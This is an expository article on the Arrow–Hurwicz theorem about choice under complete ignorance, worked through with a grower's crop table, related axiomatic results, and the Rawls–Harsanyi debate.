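# The Arrow–Hurwicz criterion: choosing under complete ignorance by the best and worst outcomes

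## Choosing when the outcomes are known but their chances are not

The Arrow–Hurwicz criterion is a result in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. It applies to someone who knows what each option would lead to in every circumstance but has no information about which circumstance to expect. In 1972 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz published a proof that if such a person chooses consistently, treats no circumstance as special, and is unaffected by how finely the circumstances are divided, then only the best and worst outcomes of each option can affect the choice. People still argue about the theorem because its conclusion seems strong for such mild-looking conditions.

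### Acts, states and two ways of not knowing

Decision theorists break a choice into acts, states and outcomes. An *act* is an option open to the chooser. A *state* is a way the world might be; Yaari, in *Kenneth J. Arrow's Work on Coping with Risk and Uncertainty*, likens it to a possible answer to the question "how are things going to turn out?" An act and a state together determine an *outcome*, and the *utility* of an outcome is a number that measures how good it is for the chooser.

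Suppose a grower must plant one of three crops in a valley that nobody has farmed before. The season may turn out dry (s1), mixed (s2) or wet (s3), and the grower knows how well each crop would do in each:

| Act | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Crop A yields the same in any weather. Crop B does well unless the season is dry, and crop C is worth planting only if the season is wet.

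With good rainfall records, the grower could put a probability on each state and compare *expected utilities*, each found by multiplying the utility in each state by that state's probability and adding the results. If the dry season had a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, A would have the highest expected utility, with 4 against 2.5 for B and 1.2 for C. If the wet season had the probability of 0.8 instead, C would be highest, with 9.6 against 8.1 for B and 4 for A. Choosing with known probabilities is called choice under *risk*. Under *complete ignorance*, the grower still knows every utility in the table but has no records or anything else that favours one state over another.

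The distinction owes its usual name to the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Zappia (2022), in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*, explains that for Knight, people can measure a chance by working it out from general principles, as in a fair game of dice, or by counting how often something happens in similar cases, as insurers do. Where neither method works, people can only form what Knight called estimates. He thought that economics could not explain the profits of entrepreneurs while it ignored such cases.

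Knightian uncertainty is broader than complete ignorance. A grower who thinks a wet season somewhat more likely than a dry one, but cannot say by how much, is uncertain in Knight's sense but not completely ignorant. Later terminology has not made this distinction clearer. Luce and Raiffa (1957), in *Games and Decisions*, divided decisions into those under certainty, risk and uncertainty, and many writers followed them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, objects that "uncertainty" should also cover risk, since a gambler at a fair roulette wheel is uncertain of the outcome, and speaks of decisions under ignorance instead. Whether anyone is ever completely ignorant is disputed, but we assume for now that the grower is.

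### Four rules applied to one table

The grower still has to plant something. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for the purpose, and four of them, all in circulation by 1951, dominate the literature. Here is how each scores the three crops:

| Rule | What it computes | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Worst utility | 4 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Equal-probability rule | Mean utility | 4 | 6 | 4 | B |
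| Minimax regret | Largest regret (lower is better) | 8 | 3 | 8 | B |
| Hurwicz index, α = ½ | Half the best utility plus half the worst | 4 | 5 | 6 | C |

*Maximin* tells the grower to choose the act whose worst outcome is best. A guarantees 4, and neither rival guarantees more than 1.

The *equal-probability rule*, also called the Laplace rule or the principle of insufficient reason, assigns every state the same probability and then maximises expected utility as if the problem were one of risk. With three states, each has probability one third, so B's mean is (1 + 8 + 9)/3 = 6, while A and C both have a mean of 4.

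*Minimax regret* compares each act's utility in a state with the best utility that any available act yields there, which is 4 in s1, 8 in s2 and 12 in s3. The difference is the act's regret in that state. A's regrets are 0, 4 and 8, B's are 3, 0 and 3, and C's are 4, 8 and 0. The rule chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest, which is B. An act's regret depends on which other acts are available. If C is removed, A's largest regret falls from 8 to 5.

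The *Hurwicz index* scores an act by its two extremes. The chooser fixes a number α between 0 and 1 and computes

H(act) = α × (best utility) + (1 − α) × (worst utility).

The number α expresses optimism. At α = 0 the rule is maximin, and at α = 1 it depends only on the best case. Maskin's *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) also uses α as the weight on the best outcome, but usage varies, sometimes within a single text. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes α in words as the weight on the worst case, but its formula puts α on the best.

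For the three crops, the index gives A a score of 4 whatever the value of α, B a score of 1 + 8α and C a score of 12α. A scores highest when α is below 1/3, C scores highest when α is above 1/3, and the two tie at exactly 1/3. B never scores highest, because 1 + 8α exceeds 4 only when α is above 3/8 and exceeds 12α only when α is below 1/4. Yet the equal-probability rule and minimax regret both select B by a good margin. Much of the case for B rests on its yield of 8 in a mixed season, which the index ignores because it is neither B's best outcome nor its worst.

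Maximin depends only on how the outcomes are ranked. Squaring every utility in the table preserves the ranking, so maximin still picks A. The Hurwicz index also depends on the sizes of the utilities. At α = ¼, A, B and C score 4, 3 and 3 on the original numbers, so the index picks A. On the squared numbers they score 16, 21 and 36, so it picks C. The index therefore needs a utility scale on which the sizes of differences are meaningful, as do means and regrets.

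The standard way to get such a scale comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who inferred a person's utilities from their preferences among lotteries with known chances. On their scale, an outcome with utility 8 lies midway between outcomes with utilities 4 and 12 because the chooser is indifferent between getting it for sure and tossing a fair coin for the other two. Maskin finds it "a bit odd" to require that preferences obey probabilistic axioms in a theory that rejects the use of probabilities. The requirement is odd but not contradictory, because a grower may know the chances of a coin toss and have no view about the weather in an unfamiliar valley.

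### From Wald's maximin to the volume for Shackle

Maximin entered the modern discussion through Abraham Wald, a statistician who wanted to treat statistics as a field for making decisions instead of drawing inferences. Zappia recounts that in 1945 Wald suggested that when no meaningful probabilities are available, it is sensible to choose the course of action whose worst possible outcome is best.

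Much of the work that followed came from people around the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute then at the University of Chicago. Yaari lists Arrow, Jacob Marschak, Leonard Savage, Herman Chernoff and Herman Rubin among those working there on decisions under uncertainty in the late 1940s. Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize for work on mechanism design, thought Wald's rule was too pessimistic. In February 1951 he proposed the index as an alternative in a three-page note, number 356 in the statistics series of the Commission's discussion papers.

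The index still carries Hurwicz's name, but he may have cared more about the whole family of rules that consider only the best and worst outcomes. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* argues this, drawing on the notes themselves. A rule in that family need not use a fixed α. The weight on the best case could vary with the size of the best and worst utilities, the gap between them, or their ratio. Hurwicz first characterised the family at the end of 1951, in discussion paper number 370, deriving it from general conditions on choice that he took from an earlier Cowles paper by Chernoff. The post calls this first version inelegant and suggests that Arrow later helped to clean it up.

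Zappia reports that Wald's and Hurwicz's criteria seemed ad hoc to contemporaries, including Arrow and Chernoff, because they were not derived from postulates of rational behaviour. The complaint is fair against the index of February 1951, which was presented without such postulates. Paper 370 partly answered it by deriving the restriction to the best and worst outcomes.

In the same spirit, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) studied the competing criteria through their axioms in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. This made it possible to ask what a person commits to by adopting a given criterion. In the title's metaphor, the chooser is a player whose opponent, nature, has no stake in the game. Milnor's memorandum dates from the same year as Hurwicz's notes, so the question of priority is closer than the publication dates suggest.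 The blog post on the notes says that Hurwicz's characterisation appeared before Milnor's paper, which is right for the printed version of 1954.

Savage contributed to the subject twice, and his second contribution nearly ended work on it. In 1951 he published the regret rule, which the economist Jürg Niehans had also proposed in 1948. By then Savage was already working on a much more ambitious theory of personal probability. In a 1961 letter, which Zappia quotes, he recalled that the idea had come to him in the middle of a lecture at the Cowles Commission early in 1949. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who was in the audience, liked it so much that he convened a seminar on it the next morning, which Savage resented. Savage published the finished theory in 1954. He proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will act as though maximising expected utility with a definite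 probability for every event. These probabilities are *subjective*, meaning that they describe the person's own degrees of belief and need not be based on records or dice.

If everyone should satisfy Savage's axioms, it is a mistake to choose as the completely ignorant grower does. A grower who satisfied the axioms would reveal probabilities for the weather through preferences among crops, even without being able to state them. According to Zappia, decision theorists and then economists quickly accepted this, and most of the profession came to assume that all uncertainty could be treated as risk. Zappia adds that Arrow himself helped champion the subjective approach.

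Arrow's return to complete ignorance two decades later is therefore a little surprising. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1972) appeared as the first eleven pages of a volume of essays in honour of the English economist G. L. S. Shackle. Arrow and Hurwicz reprinted it in 1977 as an appendix to a collection of their own.

In their introduction, Arrow and Hurwicz aim to characterise complete ignorance itself by finding properties of choice that fully reflect the lack of any prior information singling out a state. They observe that someone working with subjective probabilities can express complete ignorance only by giving all the states equal probabilities, an idea they trace back to the earliest calculations of Pascal and Fermat. The most important difference in their own approach, they write, is that it does not presuppose a fixed list of states.

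The grower's table shows that the equal-probability rule depends on how the states are listed. Suppose someone points out that the first rain of a wet season might fall under any of four phases of the moon, and replaces s3 with four states, one for each phase. The moon makes no difference to the crops, so each new state has the same utilities as the old s3. There are now six states, and the equal-probability rule gives each a probability of 1/6. A's mean is still 4, B's is (1 + 8 + 4 × 9)/6 = 7.5, and C's is (4 × 12)/6 = 8. Under the rule, the grower should now plant C, although no one has learned anything about the weather. The other three rules give the same advice as before, because copying a column adds no new worst case, best case or regret. Gustafsson calls this sensitivity the most influential objection to the equal-probability rule, but does not think it decisive. As Maskin remarks,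 nature can be described in many ways, so many lists of states could fit the same world. Arrow and Hurwicz therefore look for a criterion that applies across such lists and gives the same advice when a list merely repeats a state.

They place the result "much closer to Shackle's" thinking than to that of Savage and his forerunners Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. According to Earl and Littleboy (2014), in *Potential Surprise and Choice*, Shackle's *Expectation in Economics* (1949) rejected both the use of probabilities as weights and the idea of deciding by adding up scores over rival outcomes. Shackle replaced probability with *potential surprise*, which is how much something would astonish us if it happened. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, explains that Shackle's chooser compares acts by two "focus outcomes" for each, one strikingly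 good and one strikingly bad, and allows for possibilities that nobody has thought of. According to Zappia, Arrow had already singled out Shackle's theory in his 1951 survey of decision theory as the only formal theory without probabilities that deserved examination, although he doubted that it would work.

Both theories end with a chooser who attends to one good outcome and one bad one, but they differ in which outcomes qualify. Shackle's focus outcomes are the most extreme *plausible* ones, so a splendid result that would astonish everybody may not hold the chooser's attention. In the Arrow–Hurwicz theorem every state on the list counts in full, because the chooser has no grounds for calling any of them outlandish. The theories also differ on whether the list can be complete. Shackle thought that a person facing a momentous decision could never list all the possibilities. In Maskin's formal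 statement of the Arrow–Hurwicz framework, the states in each problem are exhaustive, and the chooser can redescribe them but never encounters one that was left out.

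## Why the axioms leave only the best and worst outcomes

Arrow and Hurwicz stated four conditions, Properties A to D, for a *choice rule*, which takes any finite menu of acts and picks one or more of them. If it picks several, the chooser may take any of these. Properties A and D would suit almost any theory of rational choice, while B and C express the chooser's ignorance. None of the four mentions best or worst outcomes, so it is surprising that together they make only those outcomes matter.

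### The four properties

Property A requires choices to stay consistent as the menu grows or shrinks. If a menu shrinks but still contains at least one of the acts the rule picked from it, the rule must pick exactly the remaining picks from the smaller menu. A grower who would plant crop B when crops A, B and C are on sale should not switch to A because the shop has run out of C.

Minimax regret violates this property. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) shows this with a choice among company shares, and the grower's crops show it too. Suppose the shop adds a crop E, which yields 13 in a dry season and 0 otherwise. Crop B's largest regret rises from 3 to 12, because the grower could now have had 13 in a dry season. Crop A's rises only from 8 to 9, which is now the lowest of the four. Adding E therefore switches the rule's choice from B to A, even though the grower does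 not plant E.

Property A also turns choices into a ranking, in which X is at least as good as Y if the rule picks X from a menu of just those two. A ranking must be transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Property A ensures this. Suppose all three are on one menu. If the rule picks Z, it must also pick Y, since otherwise Property A would require it to reject Y when only Y and Z are available. If it picks Y, it must also pick X for the same reason. So it picks X in any case, and by Property A it still picks X when Y is removed.

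Property B is symmetry, which means that relabelling the states or the acts makes no difference. Suppose one crop yields 3 in a dry season and 7 in a wet one, and another yields 7 in a dry season and 3 in a wet one. A grower who insisted on the first would be betting on rain, and a completely ignorant grower has no reason to make that bet.

Property C, splitting invariance, means that dividing a state into duplicates, in which every act has the same outcome as before, does not change the choice. The equal-probability rule violates it, as the example of the phases of the moon showed. In Denœux's example, the list of states distinguishes whether there is life on Mars, and an investor who follows the rule may switch shares merely on learning that Mars is lifeless. Maskin thinks that splitting invariance captures complete ignorance better than any other property.

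Properties B and C also help show that complete ignorance is a coherent state of mind. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (Giang, 2012) matches them to two principles that the statistician Peter Walley proposed for a person without evidence, and combines these into the requirement that all events that are neither impossible nor certain be equally plausible. No single probability distribution can meet this requirement. "Dry" and "dry or mixed" would need the same probability, so "mixed" would have a probability of zero. By the same reasoning, so would every other season, but the probabilities must sum to 1. The set of all possible probability distributions does meet the requirement, because across that set the probability of any such event ranges from 0 to 1.

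Property D is the weak dominance condition. If the rule picks an act, it must also pick any other act on the menu that is at least as good in every state. This seems hard to object to, since switching to the second act cannot make the chooser worse off. The condition is weak because it allows the two acts to tie even if the second is better in some states. The strong dominance condition forbids such ties and is inconsistent with Properties A, B and C.

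### The theorem and its proof

Write M for an act's best utility and m for its worst. In Maskin's restatement, a choice rule has all four properties if and only if there is an ordering of the pairs (M, m) such that

- an act whose M and m are both at least as high as another's ranks at least as high, and
- the rule picks from every menu the acts whose pairs rank highest.

The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a short proof for three states in terms of preferences. We write each act as a list of its utilities, so crop B is (1, 8, 9).

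1. Start with two states and the acts (m, M) and (M, m). Swapping the states turns each act into the other, so by symmetry they are equally good.
2. Split the second state into two duplicates. By splitting invariance, (m, M, M) and (M, m, m) are equally good.
3. Swapping the first and third states turns (M, m, m) into (m, m, M), so by symmetry these two are equally good as well.
4. By transitivity, (m, M, M) and (m, m, M) are equally good.
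5. Now take any x between m and M. By weak dominance, (m, x, M) is at least as good as (m, m, M) and no better than (m, M, M). Those two are equally good, so (m, x, M) is level with both, whatever x is.

Crop B is therefore exactly as good as a crop that yields 1, 1 and 9, and as one that yields 1, 9 and 9, so its yield of 8 in a mixed season cannot affect its ranking.

People find the fourth step hard to accept because it makes a crop that thrives in one season out of three as good as one that thrives in two out of three. But "two out of three" describes the list of states, and someone completely ignorant has no reason to think the list reflects how often each season occurs. Splitting the good seasons further could make it nine out of ten, and splitting the bad one could make it two out of ten, without changing the crop or the weather. The equal-probability rule conflicts with step 2 because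 it treats the count as evidence. A reader commenting on the blog post makes the related point that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weight the cases in the middle.

With more than three states, an act that yields M in the first state and m in all the others is as good as an act that yields m in the first state and M in all the others. For these two acts, every state after the first is a duplicate, and merging the duplicates reduces the comparison to step 1. By symmetry, the best and worst outcomes of any other act with the same extremes can be moved to states where the act lies between two acts of this kind. The same rearrangement shows why the ordering must respect both extremes. If one act has the higher best and the higher worst outcome, we can put the two best outcomes in one state, the two worst in another, and each act's own worst outcome in the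 remaining states. The act with the higher extremes is then at least as good in every state.

The converse is easier to prove. Any rule that chooses the acts ranked highest by such an ordering is consistent across menus, because the ranking does not depend on the menu. Relabelling or duplicating states does not change M or m, and improving an act cannot lower either of them.

Later authors reached the same conclusion in other ways. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, drop the states and describe each act only by the set of outcomes it might have. They keep Property A and add one axiom: if two acts share an outcome, and everything else the first might yield is at least as good as everything else the second might yield, then the first act is at least as good. For example, the sets {1, 8, 9} and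 {1, 9} share both 1 and 9. Setting aside the 9 leaves 1 and 8 against 1, so {1, 8, 9} is at least as good as {1, 9}. Setting aside the 1 instead leaves 8 and 9 against 9, so {1, 9} is at least as good as {1, 8, 9}. The two sets are therefore equally good, and the 8 again makes no difference.

Giang describes a similar result, which Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proved in 1996. They require that replacing one outcome in a set with a better one never makes the set worse, and that tiny changes in outcomes never cause a jump in the ranking. Gradually raising the 8 in {1, 8, 9} to 9 cannot make the set worse, and gradually lowering it to 1 cannot make the set better. Both changes end at {1, 9}, so the two sets must rank equally. These results show that the conclusion does not depend on the details of Arrow and Hurwicz's framework. They are not wholly independent support, though, because anyone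 who describes an act by its set of outcomes has already decided that the number of states behind each outcome is irrelevant.

### How many rules remain

The theorem narrows the field to a large family of rules. The least helpful one treats all acts as equally good and always picks the whole menu. It has all four properties because they never require the chooser to prefer one act to another. The family also includes maximin, the Hurwicz index and *maximax*, which compares only best outcomes.

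Another member compares the worst outcomes first and uses the best ones to break ties. It picks crop A, as maximin does, but the two rules differ when the worst outcomes are equal. Ben Larbi and colleagues list the tie-breaking rule among their examples, and *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) applies it to games in which players do not know what kind of opponent they face.

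Some rules in the family also combine the two extremes in ways that no fixed α can reproduce. For example, when utilities are never negative, a rule can score each act by M²(m + 1). The score never falls when M or m rises, so the rule has all four properties. Crop A scores 16 × 5 = 80, crop B scores 81 × 2 = 162 and crop C scores 144 × 1 = 144. The rule picks crop B, which the Hurwicz index does not pick at any α.

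So the theorem does not establish the Hurwicz index, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. In *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, Heal and Millner (2013) cite the 1977 reprint for the claim that Arrow and Hurwicz derived the weighted mixture of best and worst from axioms. Denœux is more careful and calls the theorem a strong argument in favour of the index, but even this overstates the result, because the theorem supports M²(m + 1) just as strongly. Milnor characterised the index itself, as *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* points out.

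### What it takes to get the index

Milnor kept Properties A, B and C and added three further conditions, which Maskin restates:

- *Strict preference*: if one act is better than another in every state, the rule never picks the worse one while the better is available.
- *Continuity*: if the rule picks an act in each of a series of problems whose utilities approach certain limits, it also picks that act in the limiting problem.
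- *Linearity*: multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, does not change the choice.

Property D no longer needs to be assumed separately. If one act is at least as good as another in every state, raising all its utilities by a tiny amount makes it better in every state, so the chooser prefers it. As that amount shrinks to zero, continuity implies that the original act is still at least as good as the other.

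We can find α by comparing an act whose best utility is 1 and whose worst is 0 with acts that yield the same utility in every state. A sure utility above 1 is better than the uncertain act, and a sure utility below 0 is worse. The threshold between better and worse therefore lies somewhere from 0 to 1, and by continuity the sure utility at that threshold, which we call α, is exactly as good as the uncertain act.

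Linearity then carries the result to every other act. Multiply all the utilities by M − m and add m. The worst outcome moves from 0 to m, the best from 1 to M, and the sure utility from α to

m + α(M − m) = αM + (1 − α)m.

Any act with extremes M and m is therefore as good as a sure utility equal to its Hurwicz index. A larger sure utility is better than a smaller one in every state, so acts with a higher index rank higher.

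The axioms imply that each chooser has some α, but its value depends on the chooser's attitude. A single comparison reveals it. If a grower finds crop A, which has a certain outcome of 4, exactly as good as crop C, whose outcomes range from 0 to 12, then the grower's α is 1/3. The grower must use the same α in every other decision under complete ignorance, whether about crops or surgery.

Linearity keeps α the same however much is at stake. The score M²(m + 1) violates linearity, because dividing every utility in the table by ten changes the scores to 0.224, 0.891 and 1.44 and moves the choice from crop B to crop C. The argument for linearity is that a utility scale built from lotteries, like an everyday temperature scale, has no natural zero or unit, so a choice should not depend on which ones someone picked. This is a good argument against M²(m + 1) as it stands, but it is less convincing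 against a chooser who wants to be more cautious when more is at stake. Such a person could measure the stakes against a fixed outcome, such as losing the farm, but linearity rules out giving that outcome a special role.

Continuity matters much less. Maskin proves that if we drop it and restore Property D, the rule still picks only acts with the highest index for some α, but it may pick some of the tied acts and reject others. An example, with α = 0, is the rule that compares worst outcomes first and uses best outcomes to break ties.

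### What it takes to get maximin

Milnor also showed that replacing linearity with a condition called *convexity* leads to maximin. Convexity requires that if the rule picks two acts, it also picks any act on the menu whose utility in every state is halfway between theirs.

The acts (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) are equally good by symmetry. Their midpoint, (0, ½, ½), must be at least as good as either by convexity. By the Arrow–Hurwicz theorem, only the best and worst outcomes matter, so lowering the best outcome from 1 to ½ does not make an act worse. Repeating the step with (0, 0, ½) and (0, ½, 0) lowers the best outcome to ¼, then to ⅛, and so on. By continuity, a sure utility of 0 is at least as good as the original act, whose best outcome was 1. By dominance it is no better, so the two are equally good. The argument works for any m and M, so every act is exactly as good as getting its worst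 outcome for certain, which is the maximin rule. Crop B, even with outcomes of 8 and 9, is therefore only as good as a certain 1.

This is a drastic result for a condition that seems to require little more than that compromise be acceptable. In *Characterizing cautious choice*, Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) interpret convexity as meaning that someone content with either of two acts "does not mind tossing a coin" between them. On a utility scale built from lotteries, a fair coin toss between two acts has, in each state, an expected utility halfway between theirs. The toss also seems harmless, since either result leads to an act that the chooser was happy to take.

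Convexity in effect assumes that hedging never hurts. The Hurwicz index violates it whenever α is above 0. At α = ½, the acts (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) each score ½, but their equal mixture, (0, ½, ½), scores only ¼ because mixing halves the best outcome and leaves the worst unchanged. With two states, an equal mixture of (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives a sure ½, which is better than either act for a chooser with α below ½ and worse for one with α above ½. Together with the other axioms, convexity allows only complete pessimism (α = 0).

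Someone who favours the index can reply that the toss's score depends on the order of calculation. The toss scores ¼ if we average over the coin within each state and then look for the best and worst outcomes. If we instead score each act first and then average over the coin, the toss scores ½ and is harmless. Convexity assumes the first order, but being ignorant about the weather does not seem to be a reason to prefer either. Convexity is therefore better seen as a substantial assumption about attitudes to hedging than as part of what ignorance means.

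Milnor's axioms for maximin also need finite lists. Mosquera and colleagues give an example with infinitely many acts and states, both labelled by whole numbers. An act's utility rises with its number minus the state's, but levels off towards a floor and a ceiling. Every act's utility comes as close as we like to the same floor in some state, so maximin ranks all the acts equally, although act 2 is better than act 1 in every state. Maximin therefore conflicts with strict preference in such cases. Their own characterisation of maximin replaces strict preference with a condition close to Property D.

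### Doing without lotteries

Linearity and Milnor's form of convexity make sense only if the sizes of utility differences mean something. Both therefore depend on the lottery-based scale that Maskin found odd in a theory without probabilities. Maskin then asks which results hold without that scale. The Arrow–Hurwicz theorem still holds, because its proof uses only the ranking of outcomes, but the derivation of the index fails.

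Maskin also derives maximin, replacing convexity with two other conditions. *Ordinality* requires that the choice depend only on how the outcomes rank, so rescaling the utilities makes no difference if their order stays the same. *Weak pessimism* requires that in at least one problem the rule picks an act and rejects another with a higher best outcome. This excludes maximax and the rule that treats all acts alike, and seems to require only a little caution.

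A single cautious choice is enough to force maximin. In the problem where the rule shows caution, the rejected act must have the lower worst outcome, or Property D would have required the rule to pick it too. The range of the picked act therefore lies strictly inside the range of the rejected one. Ordinality, with some help from dominance, requires the same preference whenever one act's range lies strictly inside another's, because no information about sizes remains to distinguish the cases. Crop A's range (4 to 4) lies inside crop B's (1 to 9), which lies inside crop C's (0 to 12), so a grower who has been cautious even once must rank them A, B, C. Extending the argument to the remaining cases shows that the rule always prefers the act with the higher worst outcome, and continuity settles ties.

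A chooser who knows only how the outcomes rank therefore cannot be moderately cautious. When α is strictly between 0 and 1, the index allows the grower to give up a little security for a large enough gain, but this requires a measure of how large the gain is.

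## Whether the outcomes in between should count

Suppose a seed merchant offers the grower a poor strain of crop B that yields 2 in a mixed season instead of 8 and is otherwise identical. Anyone who chooses by best and worst outcomes must rank (1, 2, 9) and (1, 8, 9) equally. They must also tie any acts (m, x, M) and (m, y, M) where x and y lie between m and M and y is greater than x, although the second act is never worse and sometimes better. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* points out that every rule in the Arrow–Hurwicz family ties them, so changing α does not break the tie.

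At any α below 1, the Hurwicz index also ranks a crop that yields 1.1, 1.1 and 9 above crop B, so a gain of 0.1 in a dry season outweighs a loss of 6.9 in a mixed one.

The choice can depend on a state in which the acts do not differ. At α = ½, crop C beats crop A by 6 to 4. Now add a fourth possible season in which both crops yield 20. A's score rises to 12 and C's only to 10, so under the index the grower should switch to A because of a season in which the two crops do equally well. Maskin's condition of *independence of non-discriminating states* forbids this. It requires that adding states in which all the acts are equally good does not change the choice. The index violates this condition, which the equal-probability rule satisfies.

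### The trouble with averaging

Averaging over the states is the obvious way to count the outcomes in between, but it makes the choice depend on how finely someone has divided the states, as when dividing them by the phases of the moon changed the choice from crop B to crop C. Gustafsson reports that the economist Ken Binmore considers this a decisive objection to the equal-probability rule, because a completely ignorant person has no reason to treat duplicates of one state as separate and equally probable.

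Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, extends the complaint to any method that derives probabilities from the list of states alone. Such a method assumes the list will never need revising. It is odd to be that sure of the list while knowing nothing about how likely each state is. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, likewise argues that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution, since an ignorant person has the same degree of belief in "wet" as in "wet under a full moon".

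On the other side, Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, shows that two of the axioms behind expected utility imply the equal-probability rule for a chooser who knows the possible states but has no information about how plausible each is. Anyone who rejects equal probabilities in that situation must therefore also reject part of expected utility theory. That is a real drawback, but Sinn assumes the chooser starts with a settled list of states, which Binmore thinks an ignorant person lacks.

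### Rawls and Harsanyi behind the veil

The same disagreement arises in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles rational people would choose for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, where they know how societies work in general but not which person they will be. Here people correspond to states, and social arrangements to acts. If the three columns of the grower's table are three people, arrangement A gives each of them 4, B gives them 1, 8 and 9, and C gives two of them nothing and the third 12.

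Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, explains how people starting from this position reach opposite conclusions. The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi had used the same device before Rawls, but gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone. Their chooser maximises average utility, which for a fixed population means maximising the total, and so picks B. Rawls's chooser maximises the utility of the worst-off person and so picks A.

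Arrow finds two arguments for maximin in Rawls. The first is that a whole life is at stake, so great caution is reasonable. Arrow replies that Vickrey and Harsanyi's measure of utility already reflects caution about risk. The second is that the probabilities are ill defined and should not enter the calculation. Arrow treats this as part of an unresolved controversy over whether probabilities can express all uncertainty. He mentions his theorem with Hurwicz among the alternatives to the view that they can.

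Rawls took up the theorem a year later, in *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave* (1974). *The ignorant observer* (Gajdos and Kandil, 2008) reports that he saw the Arrow–Hurwicz model as a step towards a formal derivation of maximin. But the theorem lets the best-off person count as well as the worst-off, so deriving maximin takes a further axiom, such as convexity, to exclude the best-off.

Splitting invariance is also harder to defend here than in the valley. Duplicating a column now means adding a person in the same position as someone else. If that makes no difference, a society with one destitute person and a million comfortable ones is no better than a society with a million destitute people and one comfortable one. The grower could call the list of seasons arbitrary, but a list of people is not arbitrary in the same way. A Rawlsian would have to add that the choosers do not know how many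 people are in each position, or that the numbers should not matter to justice.

Many critics dislike maximin because it neglects everyone except the worst off. In Arrow's example, maximin seems to require a medical procedure that keeps some people barely alive but costs so much that it reduces everyone else to poverty. Rawls replied that such cases do not occur in practice, because the prospects of the better off and the worst off rise together. Arrow doubts this, and adds that if it were true, maximin and maximizing the sum of utilities would lead to the same policies. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, concluded that Rawls had not produced a viable alternative to utilitarianism.

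In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls called maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things" and argued for the standard without relying on the rule. An objection to the rule therefore need not count against the standard.

Gajdos and Kandil ask whether ignorance itself favours either side. They represent it by the set of all probability distributions over who the chooser might be, and put everyone's utilities on a common scale. Their axioms lead to the score

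V = θ × (lowest utility) + (1 − θ) × (average utility),

where θ lies between 0 and 1. Harsanyi's rule is the case θ = 0 and Rawls's is θ = 1. With the numbers in the table, A scores 4, B scores 6 − 5θ and C scores 4 − 4θ, so the chooser picks B when θ is below 0.4 and A when it is above. Since θ expresses an attitude to uncertainty, they conclude that the demand for impartiality cannot settle the dispute.

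Gajdos and Kandil recommend a value of θ strictly between 0 and 1. At θ = 1, the chooser must consider being the worst-off person for certain at least as good as not knowing who they will be, which Gajdos and Kandil think is very unlikely. At θ = 0, the chooser is indifferent between giving one of two people everything and giving each of them half. The objection to this indifference goes back to the economist Peter Diamond. Any θ above 0 favours the equal division. When θ is below 1, the rule also counts everyone in the middle, through the average, and so violates splitting invariance.

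Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, instead locates the dispute in the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that some small enough chance of a terrible outcome is worth accepting for a gain. Daskal thinks that rejecting the axiom is the most natural reply for a Rawlsian, but that this reply still fails to establish Rawls's principle.

### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

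So far the intuition that the middle counts has been set against the argument for splitting invariance. Gustafsson proves that they cannot both be right, given three other conditions that few people want to reject. The five conditions are

- *transitivity* of "at least as good as",
- *expansion consistency*: adding an act to the menu does not change how two acts already on it compare,
- *pairwise symmetry*: if the only two acts on a menu differ just by swapping the outcomes of two states, they are equally good,
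- splitting invariance, and
- the strong dominance condition.

The proof needs only the utilities 1 and 2. It starts with two acts and two states:

| Act | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 2 |

It then splits s2 into two duplicates and adds a third act, R:

| Act | s1 | s2′ | s2″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 1 |

1. In the first table, P and Q are equally good by pairwise symmetry.
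2. After the split they are still equally good, by splitting invariance.
3. Adding R does not change this, by expansion consistency.
4. If Q and R are the only acts, they differ just by swapping the outcomes of s1 and s2″, so they are equally good by pairwise symmetry.
5. Adding P does not change this either, by expansion consistency.
6. By transitivity, P and R are equally good.
7. But R is better than P in s2′ and the same in the other two states, so strong dominance requires R to be better. This is a contradiction.

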